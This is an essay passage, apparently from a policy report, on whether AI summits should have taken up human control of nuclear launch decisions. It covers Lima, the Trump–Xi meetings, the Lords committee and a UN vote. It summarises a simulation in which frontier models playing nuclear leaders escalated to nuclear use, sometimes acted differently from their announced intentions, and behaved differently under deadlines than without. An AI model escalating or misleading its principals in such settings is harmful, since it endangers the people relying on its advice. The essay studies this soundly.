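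This is a good argument against the fear that a government will let AI decide. The commentary also claims that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered the alternative. Sullivan's account of a negotiation lasting more than a year suggests that it was not easy, at least on the wording. The argument also doesn't address the concern of Saltini, Pan and Lin, who are mainly worried about what a leader is told. The commentary itself raises much of this concern. It warns that AI could mislead leaders through deception and error, and that new manoeuvring missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten.

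Sullivan defended the statement more modestly, as a basic principle on which the two countries could build, and hoped that others would carry it forward. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also valued it mainly as proof that major powers could agree on the subject. On this view, the narrow wording is forgivable provided that later agreements add to it.

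### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by early December. Before their Beijing summit in May, Chatham House urged them to reaffirm the Lima statement and to go beyond launch decisions, for example by discussing how to communicate in an emergency caused by an AI error. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's remarks suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. China announced an AI dialogue but gave no timetable, and Washington had issued no matching statement when CSIS published its analysis the week after the summit.

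The two governments agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington in September to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from both governments, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident. The term might cover both a false alarm in a warning system and a cyberattack by a commercial model.

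The leaders discussed nuclear weapons in Washington in connection with Iran. The White House said they agreed that Iran could never have one, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi also said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, a much more general point than the one he had agreed with Biden.

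The meeting closest to the subject took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reports his remarks.

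Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters quoted, but a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation. If his summary is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war. It may be weaker on nuclear weapons, since a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling the decision to start it. It also doesn't clearly cover warning or the drafting of options. But his summary is one official's spoken account in a television interview, too loose to be read like a negotiated text, and it doesn't show whether either government's written record of the meeting names nuclear weapons.

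The official texts that clearly link human control to nuclear weapons are therefore still the Lima readouts of 2024. The AI passages from September 2026 create a place to discuss the subject but don't commit either side to do so. As of 5 December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

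## The case for and against putting nuclear command on the summits' agenda

In Britain, most of those who complained that the Bletchley summit had left out military AI were worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. People with detailed proposals for nuclear command mostly took them to governments or to the nuclear-weapon states as a group.

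### Who asked for what

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported on 1 December 2023, a month after Bletchley. It wanted the British government to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications, which goes much further than requiring human control. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee accepted that AI could make nuclear command more effective. But it feared that AI would leave less time for decisions, that an enemy might hack a system or corrupt its training data, and that users might mistake "statistical correlations" for facts.

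The committee also called the summit "a welcome initiative, but it did not cover defence", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. It was discussing autonomous weapons, to which it wanted the government to apply the Bletchley Declaration's language on trustworthy AI. Its recommendation on nuclear command did not mention the summits. In the same article, Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, also discussing autonomous weapons, found it "telling" that the summit had "explicitly ruled out" military applications, which he considered the most harmful imaginable. The summit's written remit contains no such exclusion.

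The government did not accept the ban. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, February 2024), ministers repeated their 2022 promise of human political control over British nuclear weapons. They were more accommodating about the summit. They thought the Bletchley principles were "well aligned" with their approach to military AI and agreed to look at ways of applying them more explicitly.

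Peers debated the report on 19 April 2024, as recorded in House of Lords (2024). The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, came close to linking the summits with nuclear command. He said again that the summit had not covered defence, and a few sentences later he called a ban on AI in nuclear command "a key element" in pursuing international agreement. He wanted Britain to lead but did not say in which forum. Baroness Hodgson, another member of the committee, hoped "weapon systems will be part of the conversation at future summits", but she did not single out nuclear weapons. Lord Minto, the defence minister who replied, did not mention the summits but called on other nuclear states to match Britain's promise.

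The most detailed proposals came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. They published the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) on 5 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, but they wrote it for the five nuclear-weapon states. It grew out of nearly three years of roundtables among experts from all five, including Russia and China. The two groups proposed a joint declaration that humans would keep responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the systems that support them. They also wanted each state to:

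- keep the launch command physically separate from warning and decision-support systems;
- check any AI that detects threats against another source of information;
- have a quick way to tell the others that an AI system in its nuclear command had malfunctioned.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its organisers listed nuclear command among the possible subjects of those limits. In early December 2026, the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control because of the risks from AI. Those states were not present, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

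The Lords committee, Burt and the Future of Life Institute did not ask a summit to take up nuclear command. Hodgson came closest, but her request was about weapons in general. The hosts were therefore not turning down a worked-out proposal from any of these critics, though the idea may still be a good one.

### What the summits had to offer

A nuclear war started by a false warning would be worse than almost anything the delegates discussed at Bletchley. But the severity of a risk doesn't settle which meeting should deal with it, and governments already had several places to discuss nuclear weapons. They had nowhere to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. The Future of Life Institute found that like-minded countries had held separate talks on nuclear risks and military AI, but none on the links between them. An official dialogue sponsored by the five nuclear-weapon states didn't cover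 the subject either. The gap was especially wide in November 2023, when the United States had just dropped the nuclear clause from its declaration on military AI.

Bletchley also had an unusual guest list. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, including the United States and China.

| State | At Bletchley, November 2023 | UN vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Against |
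| United Kingdom | Yes | Against |
| France | Yes | Against |
| Israel | Yes | Against |
| China | Yes | Abstained |
| India | Yes | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No | Abstained |
| Russia | No | Against |
| North Korea | No | Against |

Russia's absence from the summits matters most, because Russia and the United States hold the great majority of the world's warheads. India might also have been reluctant to make a commitment that Pakistan had not been asked to make. Still, the United States and China could have agreed to a text at Bletchley a year before Biden and Xi met in Lima.

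The UN vote gives some idea of whether the six would have agreed to anything, since none of them supported the resolution. The only states without nuclear weapons to vote against it were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nuclear states had time to consider the text, which a committee of the whole membership had already approved by 115 votes to 8 on 6 November, according to the Arms Control Association. The resolution built on earlier promises, citing the Lima statement and the British and French pledge of human control in its preamble, but the governments that had made those promises still did not vote for it.

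But the resolution asked for much more than the promises did. It covered entire command systems, and it urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines saying that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use and to report voluntarily on how they were putting this into practice. China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. A single sentence about who decides on a launch would have been much easier to accept. The vote is therefore good evidence that a summit could not have produced detailed rules, but only weak evidence against its agreeing on a principle.

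### Frontier models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The argument that best fits the summits' subject is that frontier models have the same faults when officials use them to prepare advice. A model that invents facts for a student may also invent them for an intelligence analyst. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how such models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

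The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. A nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme action than the one the model chose.

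In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of an attack on the enemy's homeland. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because of a simulated accident and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

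The rules of the game explain some of this. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, and the shift grew with the gap between the two actions. A model that led by five points won outright. A model that showed restraint therefore tended to lose territory unless its opponent was at least as restrained, and the game had no voters, allies or fallout to make a nuclear strike unattractive. The 95% figure measures what these models did in a contest that rewarded escalation, not the chance that a model would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons.

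Payne also had no human players under the same rules, so the study can't show that people would have been more cautious, though he cites earlier work in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern with confidence, and that newer models might behave differently.

The effect of deadlines is a more useful result for the summits. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75% of the games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But if the effect is real, a model could pass a safety test without time pressure and still behave very differently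 in an emergency such as a missile warning, when officials are always short of time.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and his models played leaders rather than advisers. His results bear mainly on Shanahan's worry about language models used outside nuclear command. They also came out more than two years after Bletchley, so they are more useful for deciding what a future summit should discuss than for criticizing what the first one left out.

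### China, secrecy and the other forums

Darren Jones predicted that China's attendance would keep military matters off the agenda, and his reasons are the main practical objection to including nuclear command. In UKTN he cited tensions between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy, though he still thought China should attend. Without China, he thought there would probably be some discussion, but it would be inconclusive. He pointed to the stalled UN talks on autonomous weapons, which Britain had blocked at some stages.

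Jones was right about the result, and later events support his reasoning. Two weeks after the summit, American officials sought an understanding with China at Woodside and failed, even though the talks were private and the two presidents were meeting face to face. It's hard to see how Britain could have done better with 28 countries in the room. China later agreed to the Lima statement, but that took more than a year of negotiation between two governments. The other half of his prediction was less accurate. China's absence from the smaller meeting on Bletchley's second day was not enough to bring military matters in, and the group discussed the testing of commercial models.

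Pressing the point could also have started a dispute over nuclear weapons that led the United States or China not to sign the declaration, which was valuable largely because both did. But the hosts did not need to put the subject in the declaration. The roundtable chairs published summaries that nobody had to sign, and one chair had already written that some decisions should not be handed to AI. Adding nuclear launch as an example would have committed no government to anything, though China might still have objected.

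The summit's participants were another difficulty. Britain's science and technology department organised the summit, China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, and much of the expertise came from AI companies. Few participants could have spoken for a nuclear command, and those who knew how one worked could not have discussed it in front of foreign governments and private firms. In a paper, the Future of Life Institute, which favours an agreement, lists the secrecy of the algorithms and the command systems among the obstacles. It says that demanding any transparency about them is perhaps "utopian", and that inspectors can't count algorithms as they count missiles.

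Secrecy is a strong objection to verification or detailed standards, but a weaker one to a statement of principle. Biden and Xi agreed on such a statement in Lima without disclosing anything about their command systems. The lack of defence officials also matters less for a statement of principle, since heads of government can speak for their whole administration, but most countries at Bletchley did not send their head of government.

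Defenders of the narrow agenda can also argue that other bodies were already responsible. For autonomous weapons, the UK Government named a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the most appropriate forum. That group has moved slowly. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), its talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028. Because its subject is autonomous weapons, the group would not have dealt with AI used to advise a president or warn of a missile attack.

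The forums that did consider nuclear command have achieved little on it. REAIM dropped its nuclear sentence in February 2026, and the NPT conference removed its language on AI before it collapsed in May. The same governments would have sent delegates to the summits with the same interests, which weakens the argument that the summits should have tried instead. Russia, whose objection helped to remove the NPT language, did not sign at Bletchley and could not have blocked a text there, but any rule covering the largest arsenals would still have needed its agreement.

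There is more agreement on the forum than the votes suggest. Like Russia, the Future of Life Institute wants the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss the subject among themselves first, either by adding AI to their existing dialogue on nuclear risk or through a short statement by their leaders. The UN Security Council could then endorse the result, and other nuclear states could join later. The five already have a model in their January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war. The UN General Assembly directed further work to disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and "other related multilateral and regional forums", a phrase that could include an AI summit but doesn't name one.

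### Technical work without a political text

The summits could have helped without a declaration. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the time of Bletchley to test frontier models. In its reply to the Lords, the UK Government said the Ministry of Defence would work closely with the institute on threats from frontier AI. It also mentioned research into "miscommunication and inadvertent military escalation at times of tension". Officials therefore already had a link between the institute and the ministry, and a reason to use it.

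Payne's experiment shows that some of this work needs no secret information. He used commercial models and fictional countries, and put the code online. An institute could run many more games, change the scoring to sometimes reward restraint, and give the same crisis to models with and without a deadline. It could also test models as advisers by giving them a false missile warning alongside contradictory radar data, then measuring how often the people reading their summaries noticed the conflict. Such a study would test for automation bias more directly than a game between two models.

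An institute that tests public chatbots learns little about a specialised classifier trained on classified satellite data, and RSIS notes that good results in simulations may not carry over to real operations. Governments could also ignore the findings. But an institute could publish a warning about how a widely used model behaves under time pressure without asking any state to describe its arsenal, and China, Russia and the United States could each use the result without trusting one another.

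Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. It has some experience with the subject, since its foreign ministry occasionally supported the roundtables behind the Future of Life Institute's proposals, and the last roundtable took place in Geneva in December 2024. The city also hosts the Conference on Disarmament, and the General Assembly chose it for informal talks on military AI. Swiss officials would therefore have diplomats and arms control specialists nearby if they wanted a session on how frontier models perform as crisis advisers.
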